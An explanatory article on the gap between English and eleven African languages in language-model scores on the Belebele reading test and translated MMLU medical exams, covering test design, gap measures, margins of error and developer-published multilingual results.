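# How Large Language Models Perform in African Languages Compared with English: Reading Comprehension and Medical Knowledge

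## The languages, the models and the tests

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, and people use these chatbots to look up facts, summarise documents and ask about their health. A model given the same questions in English and in Zulu will usually get more of the English ones right. The difference is large for most African languages but small for Afrikaans, a close relative of English. Researchers measure this difference with multiple-choice tests that exist in several languages, so their results depend on which languages, models and tests they chose.

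### What a language model is

A model's abilities lie in its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set most of them during pre-training. They have the model predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns facts this way as well as grammar, so training on many medical texts gives it a fair amount of medical knowledge. If a language makes up only a very small part of the collection, the model has few chances to learn its vocabulary.

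After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a comparatively small set of example questions and answers, so that it follows instructions. Some teams also pre-train the model again on text in languages they care about, which is known as continued pre-training. One example is AfroLlama, which Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) tested on a large set of African-language tasks in *AfroBench*. Its makers started with Meta's Llama 3 and pre-trained it further on text in African languages, including Xhosa and Zulu.

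Llama 3 is an open model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it. A frontier model is one of the strongest of its time, and its developer usually keeps the parameters private and sells access over the internet. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a frontier model in 2024. Ojo and colleagues point out that the makers of such proprietary systems rarely disclose their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore count how much Amharic or Sesotho text GPT-4o was trained on, so any argument that links its results to the amount of training text has to rely on estimates of what the web contained.

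### English and eleven African languages

*Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,123 languages native to Africa, but researchers can test models properly in only a few of them. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) gathers public datasets for 517 African languages. For the great majority, the only available task was to recognise which language a sentence is in. The collection has a reading-comprehension test for 25 of the languages and a general-knowledge exam for 16.

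Eleven languages recur in comparisons with English because each has both a reading test and a medical exam. Seven are official languages of South Africa. Most of the speaker counts below come from Adelani's *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), which takes them from the language catalogue Ethnologue. It gives no figures for Sepedi and Tsonga, so theirs are single counts from Ojo and colleagues. These two counts are probably too low as totals, because Ojo and colleagues' count for Afrikaans, 7 million, matches Adelani's figure for first-language speakers alone. A resource class of 5 means that a language has abundant digital text and datasets, and 0 means almost none.

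| Language | Mainly spoken in | Family (branch) | Script | Speakers in millions: first language / all | Resource class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | worldwide | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin | over 1,000 in all | 5 |
| Afrikaans | South Africa, Namibia | Indo-European (Germanic) | Latin | 7 / 17 | 3 |
| Amharic | Ethiopia | Afro-Asiatic (Semitic) | Ge'ez | 32 / 57 | 2 |
| Zulu | South Africa | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 12 / 28 | 2 |
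| Xhosa | South Africa | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 8 / 19 | 2 |
| Setswana | Botswana, South Africa | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 6 / 14 | 2 |
| Sesotho | Lesotho, South Africa | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 6 / 14 | 1 |
| Shona | Zimbabwe, Mozambique | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 7 / 11 | 1 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | Niger-Congo (Volta-Niger) | Latin | 31 / 31 or more | 1 |
| Bambara | Mali | Niger-Congo (Mande) | Latin | 4 / 14 | 1 |
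| Sepedi | South Africa | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 4 (single count) | 0 to 2 |
| Tsonga | South Africa, Mozambique | Niger-Congo (Bantu) | Latin | 7 (single count) | 0 to 2 |

Seven of these are Bantu languages. Each Bantu noun belongs to a noun class, usually marked by a prefix. Noun classes are somewhat like grammatical genders but far more numerous. Adelani counts 15 in Sesotho, 17 each in Zulu and Xhosa, 18 in Setswana and 20 in Shona. In isiZulu, the Zulu name for the language, the prefix is isi-. Words in these languages take many prefixes and suffixes, so one long word often expresses what English needs several words to say. Zulu and Xhosa are especially close to each other. Sepedi and Sesotho are also called Northern Sotho and Southern Sotho. Because seven of the eleven languages are Bantu, an average over all eleven is weighted heavily towards one branch of one language family.

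The remaining four have little in common. Afrikaans has the same basic word order as English, few word endings and no noun classes. Amharic is a Semitic language, related to Arabic, that is written in the Ge'ez script and puts the verb at the end of the sentence. Igbo is tonal and adds dotted vowels to the Latin alphabet. Bambara, a Mande language, is also tonal and adds letters such as ɛ and ɔ. It has no noun classes, which is one reason some linguists treat the Mande languages as a separate family.

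### Resource classes and their limits

The classes in the table come from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages by two counts. The first, the number of Wikipedia pages in a language, measures plain text. The second, the number of datasets in the catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium and the European Language Resources Association, measures labelled data, meaning text to which people have added answers or categories. They counted each dataset as one, whatever its size, because one task may need a million sentences and another a hundred thousand.

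| Class | Nickname | What its languages have | Languages | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | virtually no digital text or datasets | 2,191 | Dahalo |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | Cherokee |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | a small set of labelled datasets | 19 | Zulu |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | a strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | Afrikaans |
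| 4 | The Underdogs | a great deal of text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | Dutch |
| 5 | The Winners | a dominant online presence and heavy investment | 7 | English |

Researchers call languages in the higher classes high-resource and those in the lower classes low-resource, but they draw the line in different places. Alhanai and colleagues treat all eleven African languages as low-resource, including Afrikaans, and assume the same of any language that Joshi and colleagues did not rate. Adelani notes that Afrikaans is the only African language in class 3 and that the others are in classes 0 to 2. The number of speakers does not reliably predict a language's class. Igbo, with 31 million native speakers, is in class 1 along with Bambara, which has 4 million.

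The scale is convenient and widely used, but rough. The catalogues it relies on hold only some of the world's datasets, and some charge for access. When Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, added the datasets on Hugging Face, a free public repository, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards, and Azerbaijani moved from class 1 to class 4. Languages in very different situations can also share a class. Ranathunga and de Silva note that class 1 includes both Gujarati, which has 56 million native speakers and was covered by Google Translate and the main multilingual models of the time, and Gorontalo, an endangered Indonesian language with a million speakers that was covered by neither.

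Adelani objects to using Wikipedia to classify languages, because developers train models on far more than Wikipedia, and a language with a small Wikipedia may have plenty of news sites. He proposes new classes based on how much text each language has in CC100-XL, a collection that researchers filtered from a public archive of web pages. A language is in class 5 if it has more than 50 gigabytes, class 4 if more than 5 gigabytes, class 3 if more than 500 megabytes, class 2 if more than 50 megabytes, and class 1 if more than 5 megabytes or if it has a Wikipedia. Three of the eleven languages change class. Amharic rises to class 3, alongside Afrikaans. Igbo rises to class 2, and Setswana falls to class 1.

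A difference of one class, for example between Setswana and Shona, therefore means very little, because it can vanish or reverse depending on the measure used. The gap between English and every other language in the table remains under all of these measures. Both versions of the scale also describe the web of around 2020, and languages outside the original 2,485 have no class. Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026) lists 7,674 spoken languages.

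### A reading test and a medical exam

Two tests are useful for African languages because they exist in all eleven and measure different abilities. The reading comprehension test gives the model a short text containing the answer, while on the medical exam the model must rely on what it learned in training.

The reading test is Belebele, which Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues made at Meta and released in 122 language variants (*The Belebele Benchmark*, 2023). Its passages come from FLORES-200, a dataset for testing machine translation. They were taken from English-language Wikinews, a travel guide and a children's reference site, and professional translators had already put them into the other languages. For Belebele, writers composed questions about the passages in English. Translators then translated the questions and answers into each language with the translated passage beside them, and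 another annotator proofread the result. Nobody used machine translation at any stage. Because every language has the same questions, researchers can compare scores directly.

Belebele has 900 questions on 488 passages, which average 79 words in English. Each question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses at random will score about 25%, the chance level. Bandarkar and colleagues chose multiple choice because the main alternative, copying the answer out of the passage, is harder to compare across languages whose words change form a great deal. They also wanted questions that require no outside knowledge and cannot be solved by matching words. As a check, they trained a simple program that looked only at which words occurred, and it got 28% right. An invented question in the style of Belebele might run as follows:

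> Salt once crossed the Sahara on camels. Traders cut it into slabs at desert mines and carried it south, where people used it to keep meat from spoiling and paid for it in gold. In the hottest months the caravans moved at night and rested by day beside a well. If the well had run dry, the guide led the animals on to the next one before anyone slept.
>
> What could make a caravan go on without resting?
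>
> (A) Spoiled meat (B) A dry well (C) A shortage of gold (D) A broken slab of salt

Meat, gold and salt all appear in the passage, so a reader cannot find the answer by spotting a familiar word. They have to understand the last sentence to pick B, and knowing the history of the salt trade would not help.

The medical questions come from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large English exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. They gathered four-option questions on many school, university and professional subjects, largely from practice material on the web. Several of its sections are medical, and Alhanai and colleagues chose three of them: college medicine, clinical knowledge and virology. An invented example:

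> Which vitamin does the body need in order to make several of the proteins that clot blood?
>
> (A) Vitamin A (B) Vitamin C (C) Vitamin D (D) Vitamin K

The answer is D, which can't be worked out from the wording alone. If the question is in Shona, the model must understand the Shona and also have learned the fact, most likely from English text. A wrong answer may come from either failure, whereas a wrong answer on Belebele is clearer evidence of trouble with the language. Question length also varies between the medical sections. By the word counts that Alhanai and colleagues give, a college medicine question averages about 65 English words, and one in clinical knowledge or virology about 29.

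### How Alhanai and colleagues set up their comparison

Alhanai and colleagues, who work at the Ghamut Corporation in Michigan and the Gates Foundation, presented the broadest side-by-side comparison of the two kinds of test in these languages at the AAAI conference in 2025. The Foundation had released medical questions from MMLU in Afrikaans, Zulu and Xhosa in 2024, but without the virology section. The team hired a professional firm to translate virology into those three languages and all three medical sections into the other eight. The firm promised translators with experience in the subject, took 15 days and charged about $11,000. For reading comprehension, the team used Belebele unchanged.

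The researchers tested nine models. Three were OpenAI's proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, in versions dated from November 2023 to May 2024. The other six were open. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Another was Microsoft's Phi 3 Mini, which is small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The remaining three, Aya 23, Aya 101 and BLOOMZ, were built to handle many languages. Developers have since released much stronger models than these.

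The team tested the medical sections five-shot, meaning that the prompt (the text given to the model) included five example questions with their answers before each test question. The examples were in the language of the test. Belebele has no spare questions to use as examples, so the team tested it zero-shot, with none. The two tests therefore differ in both their content and the help a model gets, which complicates comparing a model's reading and medical scores in the same language.

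In both tests the instructions were in English, and only the passages, questions and options were in the African language. This is common practice, and Ojo and colleagues do the same because models follow English instructions more reliably. The results therefore show how well a model handles, for example, Tsonga content with English instructions, which is easier than a conversation wholly in Tsonga.

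In each prompt, the team told the model to reply with a single letter, and they cut off its output after three tokens. Anything other than the right letter counted as wrong, so a weak model could lose marks for not following the format. The team used one wording of the prompt for each test, whereas Ojo and colleagues tried several for each task and reported the best. The team also set the models' "temperature" to 0.7, which left some randomness in their choice of words, so a second run would give slightly different totals. They report in their reproducibility checklist that they ran no tests of statistical significance.

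The size of a test affects how much a small difference in score means. Belebele has 900 questions in each language, so one answer changes the score by about 0.1 percentage points. The medical sections have 265 scored questions in clinical knowledge, 173 in college medicine and 166 in virology, where one answer changes the score by 0.6 points.

The team also tested the models on a translated version of Winogrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options, so guessing gives 50%. They repeated the whole evaluation on English questions that Google Translate (GPT-4o for Setswana) had translated into each African language, and on the human translations machine-translated back into English. They also fine-tuned the larger Llama 3 on some of the translated questions more than 400 times, varying the languages, amount and quality of the data, to see how much this reduced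 the gap with English.

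## What counts as a capability gap

A capability gap is the difference between a model's score in English and its score on the same test in another language. Alhanai and colleagues report it in percentage points, as this reference does, but other ways of comparing the two scores can change which test or model looks worst. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 95.9% of Belebele questions correctly in English, 94.4% in Afrikaans, 79.7% in Zulu and 38.3% in Bambara. Random guessing would give 25%.

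To measure a capability gap, the questions have to be the same in every language. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of Indian languages and culture for which experts wrote separate questions in each language. OpenAI warns against comparing its scores across languages, because a low score in Tamil might only mean that the Tamil questions were harder.

### Four measures

| GPT-4o on Belebele, 2024 | English | Afrikaans | Zulu | Bambara |
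|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 95.9 | 94.4 | 79.7 | 38.3 |
| Absolute difference from English (points) | – | 1.5 | 16.2 | 57.6 |
| Score as a share of English (%) | 100 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 39.9 |
| Score corrected for guessing (%) | 94.5 | 92.5 | 72.9 | 17.7 |
| Corrected score as a share of English (%) | 100 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 18.8 |

The absolute difference is the English score minus the score in the other language. It is easy for users to interpret. For example, GPT-4o got about 16 more questions wrong per hundred in Zulu than in English.

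The share of English is a model's score in another language divided by its English score. It can make a gap sound mild. GPT-4o's Zulu score was 83.1% of its English score, yet it made about five times as many mistakes in Zulu (20.3% against 4.1%). Authors also write both point gaps and shares of English with a percent sign, so readers can confuse them. Averaged over the eleven African languages, GPT-4o's gap was 19.9 points on Belebele and 12.0 points on the virology exam, but those 12.0 points are 19.9% of its English virology score.

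The correction for guessing starts from a simple model of how a test-taker behaves. Suppose it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, and solving for *k* gives

corrected score = (score − 25) / (100 − 25).

GPT-4o answered about 345 of the 900 Bambara questions correctly. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 160 answers and got another 185 by luck. Models seldom guess this evenly. They may rule out an implausible option, or pick the option that shares words with the passage, a method that answered 28% of questions correctly in Bandarkar and colleagues' check of the test. The estimate of 160 therefore probably slightly overstates how much of the Bambara the model understood.

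Correcting for guessing can reverse a comparison. Of the four Belebele and medical tests, virology has the smallest absolute gap and the highest ratio, with GPT-4o's average African-language score at 80.1% of its English score. But GPT-4o scored only 60.2% on virology in English, so correct guesses make up a larger share of its score. After correction, its average African-language score on virology was 65.9% of its English score, the lowest ratio of the four, compared with 70.0% for college medicine.

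The last measure is the spread in scores among the African languages alone. On Belebele, GPT-4o scored 56.1 points higher in Afrikaans, its best African language, than in Bambara, its worst. That is nearly three times the average gap between English and the African languages. But the spread depends heavily on which languages researchers include. The scores in the other nine languages range from 71.3% to 82.8%, a spread of 11.5 points.

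### What an average hides

GPT-4o's mean score over the eleven languages was 76.0%. It scored about 77% in Tsonga, Setswana and Sepedi, but its Afrikaans score was nearly level with its English score, and its Bambara score was not far above chance. Without Afrikaans the mean falls to 74.2%, and without Bambara it rises to 79.8%.

Averaging the seven Bantu languages first and then weighting the five language branches equally lowers the figure to 72.2%. Weighting each language by its total number of speakers, using the counts given earlier, gives 76.6%. None of these is the correct average, and all are of little use to a health ministry in Mali that needs to know how well a model performs in Bambara.

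Averages from different studies are even harder to compare. Ojo and colleagues found that models scored higher in English than in 14 African languages, by more than 25 points for GPT-4o and more than 40 points for Gemma 2 27B, the best open model they tested. Their 14 languages include neither Afrikaans nor Bambara, and they averaged over seven tasks, including translation and arithmetic, so their 25-point gap is compatible with the 19.9-point gap on Belebele.

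### Floors and ceilings

When a model understands almost nothing of several languages, its scores in all of them are near chance. This is called a floor effect. The larger Llama 3 scored 94.6% on Belebele in English and 84.8% in Afrikaans, but between 35.1% and 40.7% in each of the other ten languages, including 36.8% in Xhosa and 35.6% in Bambara. GPT-4o's scores in Xhosa and Bambara were 44.5 points apart, so the two are not equally difficult. Llama 3 probably understood too little of either for the test to show a difference.

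Floors also distort comparisons between models. The larger Llama 3 did slightly better than the smaller one in the African languages, averaging 41.2% against 36.3%. But its gap was wider, at 53.4 points against 43.7, because its English score improved much more than its African-language average. A small gap is a good sign only if the English score is high. On virology, the multilingual model Aya 101 had a gap of just 1.1 points because it scored only 33.1% in English.

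In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested three models tuned for African languages, including AfroLlama, that scored at or below chance on multiple-choice questions even in English. Grimbly left them out of the analysis. A score well below the 25% expected from guessing usually has a cause other than lack of knowledge, such as replies in the wrong format. The smaller Llama 3 scored 16.7% on college medicine in Amharic. Blind guessing would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time, but the tables contain enough weak scores that one this low could occur by chance.

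A ceiling effect can also distort the gap. On Belebele, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.1% in English and GPT-4o scored 95.9%, which left almost no room for improvement. The average across the African languages rose from 69.6% to 76.0%, so the gap shrank from 26.5 to 19.9 points. The gain in the African languages is real, but if GPT-4o had also become a better reader of English, its score could hardly have risen to reflect that, and a harder test might have shown a wider gap. By November 2025, OpenAI was calling MMMLU, a translation of the MMLU exam into 14 languages, "saturated" because the top models' scores had bunched together near the maximum.

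### How large a difference has to be

A test is a sample of the questions that somebody could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a score of *p* per cent on *n* questions, the standard error, the typical size of this accident, is

√( *p* × (100 − *p*) / *n* ).

The standard error of GPT-4o's English score on Belebele is √(95.9 × 4.1 / 900), or 0.66 points. About 95% of samples of 900 questions would give a score within 1.96 standard errors, or 1.3 points, of the true value. This margin is widest for scores near 50%, and halving it takes four times as many questions. The standard error of a gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

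| GPT-4o, 2024 | Gap with English (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 900 questions: Afrikaans | 1.5 | ± 2.0 |
| Belebele: Zulu | 16.2 | ± 2.9 |
| Belebele: Bambara | 57.6 | ± 3.4 |
| Virology, 166 questions: Afrikaans | 4.8 | ± 10.6 |
| Virology: Zulu | 9.0 | ± 10.6 |
| Virology: Bambara | 27.7 | ± 10.3 |

By this standard, the Zulu and Bambara gaps on Belebele are clearly real, but the Afrikaans gap could be chance. On virology, the gaps for six of the eleven languages fall inside the margin: Afrikaans, Shona, Zulu, Amharic, Xhosa and Sepedi. All six gaps are in the same direction, so together they are stronger evidence than any one alone. Two African languages with Belebele scores near 80% need to differ by about 3.7 points for the difference to count, so the scores for Zulu (79.7%), Sesotho (80.0%) and Shona (81.0%) are too close to rank.

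Both languages have the same questions, and hard ones tend to be hard in both. The proper margin is therefore usually narrower than these, which are calculated as if each language had its own questions. The proper margin depends on how many questions the model got right in one language and wrong in the other. GPT-4o missed about 37 Belebele questions in English and 50 in Afrikaans. The Afrikaans gap passes the usual test of significance if roughly two thirds or more of the 37 were among the 50, but not otherwise. The published totals don't show this overlap. Grimbly has released each model's result on every question, so other researchers can do this calculation for the models in that study.

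Testing in more languages narrows the margin of error less than the number of answers suggests. GPT-4o gave 1,826 virology answers in the eleven African languages, but to only 166 different questions, so if those questions happen to be unusually hard, they affect the results in all eleven languages. Grimbly allows for this by drawing whole questions at random, with all their language versions, and recalculating the result at least a thousand times to estimate the margins of error. Drawing single answers would make the results look more certain than they are. Belebele has a milder form of the same problem because its 900 questions share 488 passages.

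Sampling error reflects only chance in which questions were selected. Adding more questions to a test does not correct a mistranslated one. Grimbly recommends that comparisons of how far a model's confidence can be trusted also adjust for question difficulty.

### Cost, speed and fluency

A model could be equally accurate in Zulu and English and still be worse for Zulu speakers because it costs more and responds more slowly. Grimbly notes that models split African languages into more tokens than English for the same text, and developers charge by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a frontier model released in September 2026, lists prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If a language takes twice as many tokens as English, the same conversation costs twice as much, and the answer takes about twice as long to write because the model produces one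 token at a time.

Many recent models reason in writing before they answer, and users can often get more accurate answers by paying for more reasoning through a higher "effort" setting. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports MMMLU scores for two open models at three effort settings. From low to high effort, the larger model's score rose by 5.0 points in French, from 79.6% to 84.6%, and by 12.7 points in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria, from 49.7% to 62.4%. Yoruba speakers therefore lose more accuracy than French speakers at low effort, and a developer who tests only at the highest effort will report a smaller gap than many users experience.

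Fluency is a separate matter. Belebele and the medical exam require only a one-letter answer, so a perfect score would be no evidence that a model can write a grammatical sentence in Tsonga. Ojo and colleagues include some tasks that require writing, such as summarising news and restoring missing tone marks and accents in Igbo and Yoruba.

### What the developers publish

Outside researchers usually test a model months after its release. Developers could cover that delay with their own tests, and some partly do, mostly using translations of MMLU. The table compares their figures for Swahili and Yoruba, the only two sub-Saharan African languages in either set, with those for French.

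| Model | What the figures mean | French | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open, 2025) | % correct, high effort | 80.2 | 60.7 | 50.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open, 2025) | % correct, high effort | 84.6 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) | % correct, high effort | 87.4 | 81.3 | 70.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | % correct, high effort | 90.6 | 86.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) | % of English score, maximum effort | 97.7 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
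| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) | % of English score, maximum effort | 98.7 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) | % of English score, maximum effort | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, 2026) | % of English score, maximum effort | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The OpenAI rows come from the gpt-oss model card and are absolute scores on MMMLU, which professional translators produced. English is not one of the 14 languages, so a reader who wants to calculate the gap needs an English score from another source or has to use French as the baseline instead.

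Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of documentation current in November 2026, has the opposite fault. It lists Global-MMLU results for 15 of the test's 42 languages, English included, but gives each score only as a percentage of the same model's English score, which it omits. The two blocks of the table are therefore in different units. Fable 5.2's Yoruba figure is twenty points higher than o3's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Dividing o3's Yoruba score by its French score gives 86%, about the level of Haiku 5.5.

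Even so, progress has been fast. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, still online in June 2026, listed five older Claude models whose Yoruba scores ranged from 52.7% to 80.3% of their English ones. Those figures came from the professional translation that OpenAI uses, so part of the rise since then may be due to the change of test, though this is unlikely to explain most of the rise. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has almost closed the gap in both languages on this kind of exam.

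The remaining gap is too small to measure well with the published figures. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score. That could be as many as 239 questions if Anthropic used all 14,042 in MMLU. Fable 5.2's gap in Yoruba is 1.5% of its English score, or about 190 questions if the English score were 90%. The excluded questions are a larger concern than sampling error, which is only about 0.7 points for the gap on an exam this long. Anthropic does not say how many questions it excluded in Yoruba or in English.

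OpenAI published less about African languages with GPT-6 Astra than it had with GPT-4o two years before. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gave absolute scores in Amharic, Hausa, Sepedi, Swahili and Yoruba, with the number of questions behind each. The benchmark tables in the GPT-6 Astra announcement include no multilingual test, although OpenAI issued the announcement in Swahili. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not break down its headline health results by language. These include a score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test built around clinicians' use of chatbots.

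Developers also publish how many languages their models cover. Google describes its open Gemma 4 models as pre-trained on more than 140 languages, with "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35. A Shona speaker can't tell from these counts how often the model will be right.

The gpt-oss and Claude tables include none of the eleven languages that Alhanai and colleagues compared, and neither table includes a reading test. Both developers give one total for the whole exam, which combines medical questions with law, history and mathematics.

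## Reading comprehension

Because the passage always contains the answer, Belebele scores mainly reflect how well a model understands the language. In African languages other than Afrikaans, only three of the nine models that Alhanai and colleagues tested in 2024 showed clear signs of comprehension.

The table shows scores for those three models and Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models, with languages ordered by GPT-4o's score. The GPT models are proprietary, and the other two are open.

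| % correct on Belebele, zero-shot | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Llama 3 70B (2024) | Aya 101 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.9 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 79.4 |
| Afrikaans | 94.4 | 93.6 | 84.8 | 77.4 |
| Xhosa | 82.8 | 76.3 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| Shona | 81.0 | 77.6 | 38.1 | 57.8 |
| Sesotho | 80.0 | 76.3 | 35.9 | 59.9 |
| Zulu | 79.7 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 59.3 |
| Amharic | 78.0 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 67.7 |
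| Sepedi | 77.2 | 64.6 | 37.1 | 59.3 |
| Setswana | 77.0 | 67.6 | 36.4 | 57.8 |
| Tsonga | 76.8 | 70.0 | 40.7 | 51.0 |
| Igbo | 71.3 | 64.4 | 35.9 | 50.7 |
| Bambara | 38.3 | 37.9 | 35.6 | 40.7 |
| Mean of the 11 African languages | 76.0 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| Gap with English (points) | 19.9 | 26.5 | 53.4 | 21.0 |

### Llama 3 and Zulu

Llama 3 70B scored 36.7% in Zulu. Poor reasoning about passages can't be the main cause, because the model did nearly as well as GPT-4o in English. After correction for guessing, its scores were about 93% in English and 16% in Zulu, so it could hardly read Zulu.

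Its Zulu score was still well above chance. Names, numbers and borrowed words often survive translation, and a model that recognises a few of them can sometimes rule out an option. Six of the nine models (both versions of Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Aya 23, Phi 3 Mini and BLOOMZ) scored between 24% and 41% in every African language except Afrikaans. Four of the six did better in Tsonga than in any of the other nine languages, although Tsonga was one of GPT-4o's weaker ones. Perhaps the Tsonga passages keep more words that a model can recognise from English, which would help a model that is mostly guessing much more than one that can read the passage.

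Afrikaans was the exception for most of these models. Llama 3 70B scored 84.8%, Aya 23 83.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7%, helped by the language's closeness to English and the amount of Afrikaans text online. These advantages don't guarantee a high score, however. BLOOMZ scored 79.0% in English but 36.7% in Afrikaans, about the same as in Zulu.

### GPT-4o and Bambara

GPT-4o performed adequately in Amharic, Igbo and all seven Bantu languages tested, but no model did so in Bambara. The nine Bambara scores ranged from 30.6% to 40.7%. Aya 101 scored highest, but its lead over GPT-4o was too small to be meaningful. On average, GPT-4o scored 6.4 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.4 points higher in Bambara.

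Alhanai and colleagues point out that no Mande language has much digital text, so related languages give a model little help with Bambara. The Bantu languages may help one another, since a model that has learned some Zulu has also learned a good deal of Xhosa. They found that models' scores correlated most closely among the seven Bantu languages and Igbo. Scores in Bambara and Amharic correlated least with those in the other African languages, but GPT-4o scored about as well in Amharic as in Setswana. A model can evidently do well in a language without close relatives if that language has enough text of its own.

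Translation errors in the Bambara passages may also lower every model's score. While all nine models score near the floor, the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the models or the passages are at fault. If a later model scored 80% in Bambara, translation errors would be unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to identify the language of its replies. It often replied to Bambara prompts in English or another language. It did the same with Sotho prompts, yet it scored 77.2% on Belebele in Sepedi (Northern Sotho) and 80.0% in Sesotho (Southern Sotho). A reply in the wrong language is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to understand.

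### Aya 101 and Amharic

Aya 101 scored 67.7% in Amharic, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo's 61.3%, even though it was much weaker in English (79.4% against 96.1%). The margin of error on the 6.4-point difference in Amharic is about 4.4 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Amharic was the only language in which Aya 101 had a clear lead, and in Zulu it was 16.6 points behind.

A Belebele score depends on how well a model understands the language and how well it can work out the answer once it understands the passage. Aya 101, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on instructions in about 100 languages, scored 11.7 points lower in Amharic than in English. GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher than Aya 101 in English, but its score dropped 34.8 points in Amharic. Aya 101 also averaged 17 points more than Llama 3 70B in the African languages, with less than a fifth of the parameters.

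Bandarkar and colleagues published the first Belebele results in 2023. The general-purpose language models they tested scored between 25.3% and 30.2% in Igbo. XLM-V, a much smaller model built for many languages and fine-tuned for the task, scored 46.8%.

Aya 101 lost its advantage in Amharic with the release of GPT-4o, which scored 16.7 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo in the language, its largest gain in any of the eleven languages. GPT-4 Turbo's weaker results in Amharic may be partly due to the Ge'ez script, which many models split into a large number of tokens.

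### AfroBench and the frontier models after GPT-4o

Frontier models improved very quickly up to GPT-4o. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 86.2% in English and averaged 36.2% in the African languages, a gap of 50.0 points. Six months later, the gap for GPT-4o was 19.9 points. AfroBench is a natural source for later results, because Ojo and colleagues have added newer models to it since they first published it.

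The full AfroBench has 15 tasks built from 22 datasets and covers 64 African languages, most of them in only a few tasks. AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version for cheaper testing, has seven tasks, including Belebele for reading, and covers 14 African languages. Six of the 14 are among the eleven languages above (Amharic, Igbo, Sesotho, Shona, Xhosa and Zulu), and the others are Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Azime and colleagues reprint the scores for several models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in their October 2026 report.

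| AfroBench-Lite reading, % correct | Type | English | Mean of 14 African languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | open | 93.2 | 45.3 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B (2024) | open | 93.4 | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| Aya 101 (2024) | open | 86.1 | 59.7 | 26.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | open | 93.4 | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | open | 25.0 | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | proprietary | 69.6 | 54.4 | 15.2 |
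| GPT-4o (August 2024) | proprietary | 84.3 | 70.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | proprietary | 63.0 | 56.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | proprietary | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |

The English scores of the proprietary models are far too low, so Gemini 2.0 Flash's difference of only 6.2 points is not good evidence that frontier models have nearly closed the gap with English. GPT-4o got 95.9% in English when Alhanai and colleagues tested it, but an updated version got 84.3% here. Llama 4 Maverick scored exactly at chance in English, although it got 97.6% of the English arithmetic problems right in the same set of tests.

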